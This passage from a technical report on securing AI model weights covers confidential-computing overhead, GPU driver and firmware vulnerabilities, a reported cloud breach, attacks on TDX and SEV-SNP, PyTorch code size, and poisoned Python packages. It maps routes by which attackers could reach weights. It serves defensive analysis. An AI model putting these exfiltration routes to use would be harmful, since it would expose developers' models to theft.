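| Inference on eight GPUs, with tuned software | About 3% |
| Inference with unmodified serving software or an unfavourable workload | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's own figure for inference is also in the low single digits. NVIDIA sells the feature, so a second measurement that agrees adds some support, though it comes from a company that also has a stake in the technology. The paper reports unfavorable results as well as favorable ones, and it explains most of the gap.

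Confidential mode slows communication, but arithmetic on the GPU still runs at almost full speed. Each CPU command to start a GPU program has to go through an encrypted channel. This increased the launch time from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds on one GPU, and by more when eight GPUs shared a confidential setup.

Generating each token with a language model takes many such launches. In a synthetic test with about 181 launches per step, confidential mode increased the time for a step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the whole sequence was recorded as a *CUDA graph*, which the CPU can submit in one go, a step took 2.50 milliseconds without confidential mode and 2.59 with it. Serving software that can't use full graphs, or that waits for the CPU at every step, still has the larger slowdown.

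Loading weights is also slower, at about 10 GB per second for each GPU. Only one CPU core at a time does the encryption for a GPU, and using more threads didn't help. At that rate, Meta's 16 inference GPUs would take about five seconds to load their shares of Llama 3 405B in parallel. This delay occurs only when an inference node starts or changes models.

Confidential mode slows training more than inference because the GPUs exchange far more data during training, and the mode encrypts the links between them. The 10–13% figure is for eight GPUs in one server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so their results don't cover a cluster like Meta's, with up to 16,384 GPUs. On present evidence, the slowdown is a weak reason to avoid confidential computing for inference but may be a strong one for training.

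### Flaws in the driver

On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 vulnerabilities in its GPU software. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 98 in the display driver, the package that contains the kernel modules, with 63 rated high severity and 35 medium. They were in the Windows and Linux kernel code, the firmware and other parts. They included reads and writes outside the intended memory, use of memory after its release, integer overflows and faulty access control. Depending on the flaw, an attacker could run code, gain higher privileges, read confidential data or crash the system.

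By Heiser's rule of thumb, a million lines of code would contain 1,000 to 3,000 bugs, so a batch of this size is not surprising. Several of the classes are memory errors that Rust is meant to prevent, which is an advantage of Nova, but Nova would not help with flaws in the firmware.

The other 16 flaws were in NVIDIA's vGPU software, which shares one GPU among several virtual machines. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that the worst, CVE-2026-47574, affects the vGPU manager on Linux and has a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. The fixed Linux drivers include version 615.71.09. An inference node that gives whole GPUs to a single virtual machine does not need the vGPU manager, so its operator can leave it out.

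The risk to the weights from a flaw in the kernel-mode driver depends on what else shares the kernel. An attacker who controls the serving program gains little from exploiting the driver, because that program already has the weights in its memory. *Containers* are isolated groups of programs that share one operating-system kernel, and code that takes over the kernel can read the memory of all of them. An attacker in another container on the same machine could therefore use a driver flaw to reach the weights. Confidential computing doesn't prevent this when the containers are in the same CVM.

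According to *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹* (이, 2026), an attacker used a vulnerability in an NVIDIA GPU driver to enter a container at NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. The company announced on December 6, 2026 that an outsider had accessed its cloud service and installed malware. The first known attempt was at about 5:25 a.m. on November 29. Some customers' virtual servers on an affected hypervisor later showed traces of communication with outside systems (이, 2026).

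Reports differ on whether the attacker used the driver flaw to reach the hypervisor. 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, a Chinese news item based on state television, says the attacker broke into the hypervisor through driver flaws. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* confirms that malware was found on some hypervisors, but notes that NHN Cloud has not explained how the attacker got there from the container. The attacker could plausibly have gone through the driver, since it runs with high privileges and containers share the host's kernel, but could also have used stolen credentials or a second flaw.

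NHN Cloud has not named the vulnerability or the driver version, so other operators can't check whether they have the same problem. It says it has isolated the affected systems, applied patches and replaced credentials. As of December 7 it had not confirmed any leak of personal data, and none of the three reports mentions model weights. But malware in an ordinary server's hypervisor could read any weights held in the server's virtual machines, and a CVM is designed to block that access.

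## The host operating system, hypervisor and board firmware

The malware at NHN Cloud was in hypervisors, which do no AI work but can reach the weights. An AI server has more software of this kind around the GPU driver, nearly all of it privileged: a general-purpose operating system, container and cluster software, and firmware from at least half a dozen companies.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards agency NIST, sorts the software on compute servers into three groups: system software such as CUDA, deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch, and resource managers such as Slurm and Kubernetes, which assign jobs to servers. The draft ranks firmware attacks among the most significant threats to AI data centers, because firmware runs beneath the operating system and stays in place when an administrator reinstalls the operating system.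 It doesn't estimate how much code any of these layers contains.

### How each layer can reach the weights

The Linux kernel keeps the tables that assign physical memory to programs, so it can read any program's memory, including the buffers through which a serving program loads its weights. After the weights have moved to the GPU, the kernel can still reach them through the GPU driver, which is a *kernel module*, or code that the kernel loads when needed, usually to operate a device. A module has the same access as the kernel, so a flaw in the module for a disk controller can also expose the weights.

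On Linux servers, the hypervisor usually combines KVM, a kernel module that runs the virtual machines, with QEMU, a program that emulates their devices. The hypervisor keeps an additional set of memory tables for each virtual machine and can read that machine's memory without the software inside it detecting this. It also assigns GPUs to virtual machines.

A *container runtime* such as containerd unpacks a program's files, chooses the directories and devices the program can access, and starts it. The runtime normally has full administrator rights on the host. It could give a second container access to the directory with the weights, or start another process inside the serving container.

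*Cluster agents* are programs that operators install on every server to start jobs, connect networks and collect statistics. The Kubernetes agent, kubelet, tells the container runtime what to run, so anyone who controls the cluster's central software can run a program on a server that holds the weights. A published NVIDIA bill of materials for GB200 racks also lists Calico for networking, Node Exporter and DCGM Exporter for measurements, and Promtail for collecting logs. None of these needs the weights, but operators often give such agents administrator rights or access to the host's files.

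The boot firmware, which on modern servers follows the UEFI standard, starts the hardware and loads the operating system. A malicious version can alter the kernel as it loads. On Intel and AMD processors, part of the firmware stays active after boot in *System Management Mode*, where it can read ordinary memory and the operating system can't inspect it.

The *baseboard management controller* (BMC) is a small, separate computer on the motherboard, with its own network connection, that lets administrators manage the server remotely. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it can change boot settings, install firmware and control how the server starts. An attacker who controls the BMC would therefore most likely reach the weights indirectly, by installing altered boot firmware and waiting for someone to load a model. Known BMC flaws include leaked credentials, insecure remote interfaces, memory errors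 and ways to move from the controller to the host.

*Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) gives about 200,000 lines of code each for Xen, a hypervisor, and Coreboot, an open-source boot firmware. The Xen figure understates the code in a typical installation, which also needs a privileged Linux system to supply its drivers. Most servers use closed boot firmware of unknown size instead of Coreboot.

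### The size of the Linux kernel

Open Source For You's *Linux Kernel Heads Past 40.98M Lines With 7.3-rc1* reports that the first release candidate of Linux 7.3, from the second half of 2026, has 40.98 million lines. About 30.9 million are code, 4.9 million are comments and 5.1 million are blank.

Even a repository's line count depends on the counting tool. The blog post *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, by sk, compares four counters on one snapshot of Linux 7.2, with totals from 40.4 to 43.2 million lines. Most of the gap arises because one counter, cloc, skips about 2.1 million lines of *device tree* files by default. These files describe circuit boards, mostly for hardware other than ordinary servers. Open Source For You's figure for Linux 7.2 matches the cloc total, so its figure of 40.98 million for Linux 7.3 probably omits these files too.

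One server runs only a small part of this code. Whoever builds the kernel selects a processor type and a set of features, and the compiler ignores the rest. Many drivers are built as modules, which the running kernel loads only if it finds the matching device. Drivers make up more than half of all Linux code, according to Leemhuis in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, and any one server contains very few of the devices they support. AMD's graphics driver, at about 6.35 million lines, is 15% of the source that sk counted, and a server with NVIDIA GPUs doesn't need it. Leaving out that driver and the device tree files removes a fifth of the total. NVIDIA's own kernel modules are distributed separately and aren't included in the 41 million lines.

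Neither sk nor Open Source For You measured a kernel as built for a particular server, and there seems to be no published line count for the kernel on an AI server. An operator could produce one, because the build system records which source files it compiled and Linux can list the modules it has loaded. Without that count, 41 million lines is probably a very loose upper limit on the kernel's share of the trusted computing base (TCB).

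Operators could also remove kernel features they don't use, but *MultiK* (2019) describes two obstacles. Automated tools for this rely on lists of required and forbidden options, which go out of date as the kernel and its programs change. A kernel shared by many programs also has to keep the code that any of them needs. The second obstacle largely doesn't apply to an inference node that runs one serving program on known hardware, but it does apply to a training cluster used for many experiments.

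### Firmware suppliers in an NVIDIA DGX B300

NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 firmware entries for this eight-GPU server, 15 for the motherboard tray and 6 for the GPU tray. The last column below is an assessment of what each part could do on an ordinary server, based on its function.

| Firmware | Entries | Makers identified | Possible route to the weights |
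|---|---|---|---|
| BMC and boot firmware | 2 | None | Altering the operating system |
| Chips that check other firmware at startup | 3 | None | Approving altered firmware |
| Trusted Platform Module, which stores keys | 1 | None | Releasing a disk-encryption key |
| Network cards | 3 | NVIDIA, Intel | Direct access to memory |
| PCIe switches | 1 | Broadcom | Data in transit between devices |
| Drives | 2 | Micron, SKH | Stored files and direct access to memory |
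| GPU boot firmware and NVSwitch, which links GPUs | 2 | NVIDIA | GPU memory and traffic |
| GPU tray controller and its programmable chip | 2 | None | Control over GPU firmware |
| Small logic chips for power and signals | 4 | None | None obvious |
| Power supplies | 1 | Delta | None obvious |

The guide identifies six makers, including SKH, which is presumably SK hynix. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1*, an earlier edition, also lists a power supply from LiteON, which makes seven. Delta and LiteON supply only power equipment, so five of the seven make parts that could plausibly reach the weights. The real number may be higher because NVIDIA doesn't identify the suppliers of the BMC, the boot firmware or the Trusted Platform Module. The table also counts each kind of firmware once, however many copies there are, and omits the CPU's microcode and the GSP firmware,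 which comes with the GPU driver.

According to NVIDIA's release notes, a later BMC release fixed a vulnerability, CVE-2026-98432, and updated Redis, a database program. The controller evidently runs a substantial software stack of its own. In the GPU tray firmware, NVIDIA fixed three vulnerabilities whose identifiers date from 2019 and 2021. People had known about these flaws for years, so a good bill of materials should have let customers find them before the fix.

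According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, administrators can install firmware through the BMC's network connection or from the host operating system. Updating the firmware on the motherboard tray's parts takes 1 hour 49 minutes one at a time, or 35 minutes in parallel. New firmware for the checking chips and the small logic chips takes effect only after someone cuts all power to the server. In a large cluster, that gives operators a strong reason to postpone security fixes.

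### What a confidential virtual machine takes out

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) removes much of this software from the TCB but adds code that an ordinary server doesn't rely on.

| Component | Ordinary server with virtual machines | Server with a CVM |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel, KVM and QEMU | In the TCB | Out |
| Host container runtime and cluster agents | In | Out |
| BMC and host boot firmware | In | Out, if the CPU checks their settings correctly |
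| Network card and drive firmware | In | Out, if files and traffic are encrypted |
| CPU firmware that isolates the CVM | Not used | In |
| Guest boot firmware, kernel and services | In | In |
| GPU driver and GPU firmware | In | In |

The isolating firmware is itself complex. AMD's technology for CVMs, SEV-SNP, relies on a security co-processor with its own operating system (*CCX*, 2026). Intel's equivalent, TDX, centers on a program called the TDX module. The module depends on almost nothing but a cryptography library, but *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), a review by Google, compares the module's scope to that of an entire operating system.

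The guest operating system is the larger part. SGX, an older Intel technology, does without one by isolating a single program with a minimal supporting library, but it is harder to use for complex AI workloads, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). A CVM puts the model's owner in charge of the guest kernel and shuts out the cloud company's administrators, but the trusted kernel is no smaller if the developer runs the same version of Ubuntu in the guest as the cloud company runs on the host.

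Attestation may also cover less of the guest than a developer expects. *SoK* (2025) describes the registers in which TDX records hashes. One covers the guest's initial firmware and configuration, and four more can cover the firmware's settings, the kernel, the boot options and events after startup. Events after startup are recorded only if software in the guest adds them. If it doesn't, a report can show the correct kernel but omit a library that a program downloaded later.

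### Attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP

Google's reviewers worked with Intel and used the Gemini model to look for bugs in the TDX module's source. They found one vulnerability that let a hypervisor fully compromise a CVM and four that could leak the module's own confidential memory. Intel fixed the flaws, the worst of which involved live migration, the transfer of a running virtual machine to another server. An inference node that can reload its model has little need for that feature.

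In October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed RMPocalypse, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP uses a table to record which virtual machine owns each part of memory, and a malicious hypervisor could corrupt this table while the co-processor was setting it up. That could give the hypervisor access to the CVM's secrets. AMD released firmware updates.

Firmware updates can't readily fix attacks on the memory hardware. In the same month, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to observe traffic between a processor and its DDR5 memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and could use them to forge evidence that a machine was protected by TDX. They extended this attack to NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs. On an AMD machine with SEV-SNP, they recovered signing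 keys that OpenSSL was using inside a guest, but not AMD's attestation keys, which stay in the security co-processor. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope for TDX and SEV-SNP.

Given these results, the hypervisor can stay outside the TCB only under two conditions. The key service has to reject machines with outdated firmware, and the developer needs some way of knowing that a machine with valid attestation keys is in a guarded building. The second condition matters because a thief with one extracted Intel attestation key might not need access to the building where the real inference nodes run.

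### NVIDIA's minimal guest

The guest remains in the TCB, so the next step is to make it smaller. In May 2026, NVIDIA released a design for this, built largely on the open-source Kata Containers project, which puts each group of containers in its own lightweight virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* pairs Ubuntu 25.10 on the host with a guest that has a hardened Linux 6.18.5 kernel and no standard distribution.

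Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* explains how the project builds the guest's *root filesystem*, the set of files with which the system starts. The first stage builds and signs NVIDIA's kernel modules and installs the packages they need. The second copies only the relevant files into a new, empty filesystem. It contains:

- NVRC, NVIDIA's purpose-built first process
- NVIDIA's kernel modules, driver libraries and tools
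- kata-agent, which starts and stops containers
- three programs for attestation and secrets
- a small placeholder container, the BusyBox utilities and some supporting files

Linux starts one process first, and that process starts all the others. In most distributions it is systemd, a large program for managing many kinds of service. NVRC only has to prepare the GPU, run kata-agent and check a few helper programs, so it gives an attacker less to exploit.

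To start a model, kubelet on the host asks containerd for a confidential container, and the Kata runtime launches the CVM. NVRC prepares the GPU. The guest then downloads the encrypted container image directly into its protected memory, so the host never has a readable copy. An attestation agent in the guest sends the CPU's and GPU's reports to the key service. Once the service approves them, the *Confidential Data Hub*, also in the guest, receives the model's decryption key and passes it to the serving container, as NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes.

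The reduction is easiest to measure by counting components. NVIDIA installs seven components on an ordinary Kubernetes node, including a container toolkit, a device plugin and the DCGM monitoring software. It installs four on a confidential node, all on the host and therefore outside the TCB. The developer instead has to trust five small guest programs: NVRC, kata-agent and the three for attestation and secrets. A policy inside the guest also makes kata-agent refuse unauthorised commands from the host, such as a request to open a shell in the serving container.

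NVIDIA gives a version for each layer but no size, so it is unclear how many lines of code this saves. The guest still has a Linux kernel and the full GPU driver. The list of files also omits the serving container, which usually includes PyTorch and many other Python packages. Using a minimal guest does not reduce the amount of container code that runs alongside the weights.

NVIDIA is open about this limit. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the exclusions are:

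- a malicious guest image from the model's own provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the CVM
- an application that logs its users' data
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels, such as timing or power use
- physical attack
- denial of service

Logging user data and denial of service matter little for the secrecy of the weights. Vulnerable inference code matters most for everyday security because it handles input from strangers. The administrator of the key service is a more direct target, since anyone who can change the list of approved hashes can have the key sent to a guest they control. Leaving out side channels and physical attacks is a serious gap for a developer who expects state-backed attackers.

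The design's restrictions also make it better suited to inference than to training. All GPUs on a server must be in confidential mode, and a job that uses several of them has to put them all in one CVM. Devices can't exchange data directly over PCIe, which is how network cards in a training cluster normally reach GPU memory. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B depended on fast traffic between servers. For inference, an 8-bit version of the model needs about 405 GB for its weights, so it fits in a single server with eight H100s, a configuration that NVIDIA supports.

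## PyTorch and the Python packages around it

NVIDIA's minimal guest does not change the serving container. Most such containers include PyTorch, which needs Python and NVIDIA's closed-source math libraries, and developers add other packages of their choice.

### Why every imported package can read the weights

Python has no security boundary between packages. When a training program imports a package, Python runs the package's code in the same process and with the same rights as the program. Programmers can mark a variable as private, but Python doesn't enforce this, and the standard library has tools for finding and inspecting objects that other code created. Any imported package could therefore find and copy the model.

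Many packages also contain *native extensions*, machine code compiled from languages such as C++. These extensions share memory with the other libraries in the same process, so a flaw in an image decoder can expose PyTorch's data.

Keeping the weights in GPU memory does little to protect them, because any code in the process can use the driver to copy them back to CPU memory. PyTorch training jobs usually run one process per GPU, so in Meta's main configuration each process would have held only 1/128 of Llama 3 405B. But operators normally install the same packages on every server, so a malicious package would run in every process and have access to all 128 parts.

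### One matrix multiplication

Many layers of software separate a line of Python from the arithmetic on the 218 MB slice of a Llama 3 matrix in the driver example. Factory's *PyTorch overview*, a machine-generated guide to the source code, outlines the PyTorch layers. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) describes how the GPU's part of the process begins.

1. A line of Python asks PyTorch to multiply an input by the slice. Python holds only a small object that leads to the slice's shape, number format and address in GPU memory.
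2. PyTorch's binding code passes the request from Python to C++. During training, the *autograd engine* also records the operation, so that it can later work out how to adjust the weights.
3. The *dispatcher* checks what kind of device holds the data and selects the matching implementation, in this case the one for NVIDIA GPUs.
4. That implementation calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for linear algebra, which picks a GPU program suited to the matrix's shape and the GPU model.
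5. If the process hasn't used this GPU program before, the CUDA software looks it up by name. The driver then sends the command to the GPU, and the GPU program reads the slice and does the multiplication.

Only the GPU program reads the values of the weights here. The other layers pass along an address, though each could use it to fetch the weights. As with the driver, the code that reads the weights is closed source.

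### How large PyTorch has become

*Flashlight* (Kahn, Pratap and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,798,292 lines in PyTorch's core components, including Python and GPU code. An automated report on the repository from January 2022, *pytorch / pytorch*, lists 1,190,840 lines of main code and, separately, 476,501 lines of tests. The Linux distribution Debian publishes a count for each version it packages, which makes years easier to compare. OpenNN's *Source lines of code* covers only PyTorch's native core. OpenNN is a competing library, but it names the directories and the counting tool, so anyone can repeat the count.

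| PyTorch version or date | Lines | Counted by | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7.1 (2020) | 1.09 million | Debian | Source package |
| January 2022 | 1.67 million | *pytorch / pytorch* | Main code and tests |
| 2022 | 1.80 million | Kahn and colleagues | Core components |
| 2.6.0 (2025) | 2.28 million | Debian | Source package |
| 2.9.1 (2025) | 2.51 million | Debian | Source package |
| 2.12.0 (2026) | 0.92 million | OpenNN | C, C++ and GPU code, without tests |

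The newest count of the whole package is about 2.5 million lines. It has no separate figure for GPU code and presumably includes tests, which a training job doesn't load. None of the figures includes NVIDIA's libraries.

In Debian's series, PyTorch grew by a little under 0.3 million lines a year. *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) gives an average of 0.4 million, but its period includes 2018, when PyTorch absorbed another framework, Caffe2. Python accounts for about 80% of the growth in Debian's counts, rising from 0.34 million to 1.47 million lines, while C++ grew by 40%. Reviewers have little time to catch up between releases, as the PyTorch Foundation (2026) supported four new versions in 2025.

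The number of packages around PyTorch depends on the environment. Zhang and colleagues found 538 Python packages across 15 machine-learning containers, along with 1,051 packages from Ubuntu's package manager and 203 from Conda, another package manager. These combined totals are upper limits for any single container. The containers' software dates from 2020 to 2022, and the totals don't describe a current training cluster.

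Native libraries are easier to count. When Zhang and Ali-Eldin trained two small models with PyTorch, the jobs used 113 and 154 shared libraries, which are files of machine code that several programs can load. A list of Python packages would miss many of these. For example, Debian's build recipe for PyTorch 2.12.1 requires separate libraries for linear algebra, text formatting, data storage formats and HTTP, the web's transfer protocol.

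### Deleting the files a job doesn't open

Most of this software goes unused in any one job. Zhang and colleagues measured how much in 15 containers that trained, fine-tuned or served models with PyTorch or TensorFlow, Google's competing framework. They ran each job and logged its requests to the operating system to see which files it opened. Then they deleted all the other files and ran the job again.

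The containers originally took up 4.5 to 15.1 GB. Deleting the extra files shrank them by 36% to 80%, and by more than half in 13 of the 15. One job trained an image classifier for 13 days and reached the same accuracy with and without the extra files. In several containers, the job used only a 155 KB file from cuDNN, an NVIDIA library for neural networks that takes up about 1.55 GB.

The number of known vulnerabilities fell by 66% to 99%, but this overstates the gain in security. In one of the two containers with a 99% reduction, 462 of the 887 vulnerabilities belonged to linux-libc-dev, which contains header files for compiling programs, not the Linux kernel itself. Deleting it therefore shortened the scanner's list much more than it reduced the risk.

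Few of the known vulnerabilities were in machine-learning packages, although these made up most of the containers' size. The scanner reported only one for PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues ask whether such packages are more secure or whether people have examined them less closely. Less scrutiny seems at least as likely an explanation, given how much of the code is recent or closed.

### Removing code inside the libraries

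A job that calls a single function in a library needs the whole file, which is 841 MB for PyTorch's main GPU library, so deleting files can't remove the unused code inside it. Zhang and Ali-Eldin therefore built Negativa-ML, which removes code from inside libraries. It traces which CPU functions a job calls and which GPU programs the job requests, then overwrites the rest with zeros. It doesn't need source code, so it also works on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

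They tested it on ten jobs in four frameworks. The table gives the five that used PyTorch directly or through the inference server vLLM.

| Job | Libraries | Total size | CPU functions | CPU functions removed | GPU code removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small image model | 113 | 3,762 MB | 616,000 | 93% | 75% |
| Inference with that model | 111 | 3,569 MB | 616,000 | 93% | 75% |
| Training a small translation model | 154 | 2,901 MB | 615,000 | 93% | 72% |
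| Inference with that model | 154 | 2,901 MB | 615,000 | 93% | 73% |
| Inference with Llama 2 7B in vLLM | 170 | 3,884 MB | 873,000 | 93% | 72% |

All the jobs still gave the same results after the removal. The reduction in GPU code matters less for security than its size suggests, because more than 80% of the removed GPU blocks were for other generations of GPU, which the test hardware could not have loaded. The reduction in CPU code is more useful, since only about 43,000 of 616,000 functions remain in the first job.

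Inference used almost as many libraries as training with the same model. For the image model, training and inference shared 96% of the functions that either used in PyTorch's main GPU library. An inference node that keeps PyTorch therefore has almost as much software at this layer as a training node, even though its work is simpler. Reducing that software requires removing unused code or replacing PyTorch, as some small inference programs do.

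A tracing tool can only find the code that a job uses during the test. Training the image model and training the translation model shared only 12% of their GPU programs, so a library cut down for one would probably fail on the other. Error handling and recovery code may not run during a test. Zhang and Ali-Eldin's training jobs used a single GPU and models of at most 65 million parameters, so their tests could not show which functions a large cluster needs.

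In *MergeShuffle*, Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2026) went further, removing about 95% of the CPU code in seven PyTorch libraries for a small image model. Their newer tool replaces unused code with an instruction that interrupts the program, so calling a removed function should crash it. After a crash, an inference node can usually restart while another node answers the request. In a training run on thousands of GPUs, the same crash could stop the whole job and lose the work since the last checkpoint.

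The main argument for removing rarely used code is that it can be dangerous. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, was in an optional feature that most users didn't need. But removal doesn't isolate the functions that remain, and it would keep a malicious function that ran during the test. The altered libraries no longer match their suppliers' published hashes, so the developer has to vouch for them and trust the removal tool, which becomes upstream code.

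### How small a framework can be

Kahn and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, wrote a small framework, Flashlight, from scratch instead of cutting down a large one. It has 27,173 lines, about 1.5% of their count for PyTorch. It has 60 basic operations, compared with PyTorch's 2,166, and builds other operations by combining them. For example, a developer who wants to change how numbers are added may have to change all 55 PyTorch operations that include an addition, but only one operation in Flashlight.

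Some of the difference comes from Flashlight's use of other libraries, which the line count excludes. Flashlight generates much of its GPU code through ArrayFire and also uses NVIDIA's cuDNN and NCCL. Even without its tensor library, PyTorch has 924,000 lines by Kahn and colleagues' count, 34 times as many as Flashlight. Their figures for Flashlight are inconsistent, with one appendix table listing 17,000 lines, but either figure is far smaller than PyTorch's.

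To keep Flashlight small, its developers left out model servers, integration with cluster management software, and minor speed improvements that would have complicated the code. They meant it for research, not production. Users write their models in C++, which has far fewer machine-learning packages than Python.

Despite these sacrifices, Flashlight trained six models faster than PyTorch 1.8 in Kahn and colleagues' tests, on one GPU and on eight. The largest model had 406 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3 405B, and fitted on one server. Flashlight is good evidence that the basic mathematics of training needs tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions. It is weaker evidence about how much code is needed to train on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, where much of the work is recovering from failures and splitting up the model.

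Two other small frameworks are similar in size. OpenNN has 37,069 lines of C++ and GPU code. *VibeTensor* (2026) describes a framework written entirely by AI agents, with a C++ and GPU core of 63,543 lines, again without third-party code. The effort of writing a replacement is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2022. A developer would still have to verify that the new code is correct, and the GPU driver would stay the same.

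### Compromised packages

PyTorch's maintainers publish a test version every night. In December 2022, these nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the maintainers kept on their own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and Python's installer installed the copy from PyPI instead. People who used the installer to get a nightly build for Linux between December 25 and December 30 received the malicious package. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

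Once imported, the package gathered environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out disguised as DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up internet addresses. It took only files smaller than about 100 KB, so it could not have stolen a large model's weights directly. The maintainers renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder under the old name.

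In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that programs use to call many companies' models. LiteLLM's maintainers linked the breach to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that their build system used and that attackers had compromised earlier. Trivy is also one of the two scanners that Zhang and colleagues built into their measuring tool. One of the malicious LiteLLM versions installed a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware could run even in programs that never imported LiteLLM. PyPI blocked the versions within hours.

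A month later, attackers did the same to Lightning, a package that organises PyTorch training loops. Importing either of two malicious versions started code that stole credentials. This was potentially the most direct of the three attacks, because Lightning normally runs in the process that holds the model. The remedy was to return to an earlier version and replace any credentials on the affected machines.

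All three attacks targeted credentials, but the same access would have let the malware read weights in memory. Attackers can also use stolen credentials to copy weights directly if those credentials give access to the storage that holds checkpoints. Malicious code can also come from a saved model rather than a package index, since some model formats can run code when a program loads them.

### Why training makes this layer hard to fix

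An inference node can keep the same packages for weeks. Reviewers approve a container once, and the key service releases the weights only to containers with the approved hash. A hijacked package then reaches the weights only if it passes the next review.

Researchers who train models can't work this way, because their job is to change the code. They try new model structures, optimizers and ways of preparing data, and often install packages to do it. Most of these experiments need to read the weights, and many need to write them. A reviewer would have trouble telling a routine that copies weights for analysis from one that copies them for theft. RAND's two-person approval at SL3 would delay every experiment if a developer applied it to all research code.

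Attestation is also incomplete, because PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, translates parts of a Python program into new GPU programs while the job runs. A hash of the container covers the compiler but not these programs, which depend on the researcher's code. The removal tools don't suit experimental work either, because a new experiment may call functions that earlier ones did not.

Developers can still reduce the risk without restricting what researchers write. A private package index that accepts only reviewed versions would have blocked the fake torchtriton package, and waiting a few days before accepting new releases would probably have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases. Data preparation and progress reporting can run in separate processes that have no access to the GPU or the weights. Blocking internet connections makes it harder to send anything out. These measures don't protect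 the weights from code inside the training process, which still has to exchange them with thousands of other GPUs.

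## Collective communication libraries and RDMA networking

PyTorch uses NCCL, the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library, for these exchanges. NCCL runs in the same process as the model, on top of network plugins, drivers, firmware and switches from several companies. Training clusters and inference spread over several servers need all of these layers. When a whole model fits on one server, inference can run without most of them.

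### How NCCL sets up a group of GPUs

NCCL is open source, but NVIDIA documents its functions better than its inner workings. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, analysed the code of version 2.19.1. Setting up a group of GPUs goes roughly as follows:

1. The processes that control the GPUs receive a shared identifier and use it to join a group, called a *communicator*. Each GPU in the group gets a number.
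2. NCCL examines how the GPUs and network cards are connected. It arranges the GPUs in rings, in which each GPU sends to the next one, and in trees.
3. It creates *channels*, each with its own buffer and its own group of GPU threads. Large tensors are split among the channels.
4. It opens connections. GPUs in the same server get direct access to one another's buffers. For GPUs in different servers, a CPU thread called the *proxy* registers the buffers with the network card.

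The training program can then call collective operations such as *all-gather*, which gives every GPU the parts that the others hold. Suppose four GPUs in a ring each have a different quarter of a weight matrix. In the first round, each GPU sends its quarter to the next GPU. In the second and third rounds, each GPU stores the quarter it has just received and passes on a copy. Every GPU then has the whole matrix. A ring of *k* GPUs needs *k* − 1 rounds.

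An *all-reduce* adds up numbers from all the GPUs and gives each GPU the totals. Training uses it for *gradients*, the numbers the optimizer uses to update each weight. In a ring of four GPUs, each GPU divides its gradients into four segments. For three rounds, each GPU adds an incoming segment to its own and passes on the sum, until it has the total for one segment. The GPUs then pass these totals around the ring for three more rounds, so that each GPU has all four. A ring of *k* GPUs needs 2(*k* − 1) rounds. The first half, which computes the totals, is called a *reduce-scatter*.

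### The path over NVLink and RDMA

Within a server, the data normally travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. GPU threads copy the data into an intermediate buffer and then to its destination, so it doesn't pass through CPU memory. If the GPUs can't reach each other directly, or the direct route is slow, NCCL sends the data through CPU memory instead.

A transfer between servers has more steps:

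1. The receiving server sends a short message with the address of a free buffer and the key needed to write to it.
2. On the sending server, GPU threads copy a chunk of the tensor, typically up to 512 KiB, into a buffer.
3. The proxy thread tells the network card to send the chunk. The card reads the buffer, and the card at the other end writes the data into the receiving buffer.
4. GPU threads on the receiving server copy the chunk to its destination.

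The buffers are in GPU memory if the network card can access it directly, a feature that NVIDIA calls *GPUDirect RDMA*. NCCL uses this only when the card and the GPU share a PCIe switch. Otherwise the buffers are in CPU memory, as they are for NCCL's low-latency protocol for small messages. Plaintext weights can therefore pass through CPU memory even in a job that keeps its model on the GPUs. *NCCLZ* (2026) describes a version of NCCL that compresses data in transit, which would add code that reads the values.

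### What each way of splitting the work sends

The contents of this traffic depend on how the developer divides the training job. Most large jobs combine several of the methods below. *Activations* are the intermediate results that a model computes from its input.

| Method | What each GPU works on | What it exchanges | Do weights cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | The whole model, with a share of the data | Gradients, by all-reduce | Normally only a starting copy |
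| Sharded data parallelism | The same, but it stores only a share of the weights between steps | Weights, by all-gather, and gradients, by reduce-scatter | Yes, throughout training |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each matrix | Activations and their gradients | No |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Activations forwards, their gradients backwards | No |
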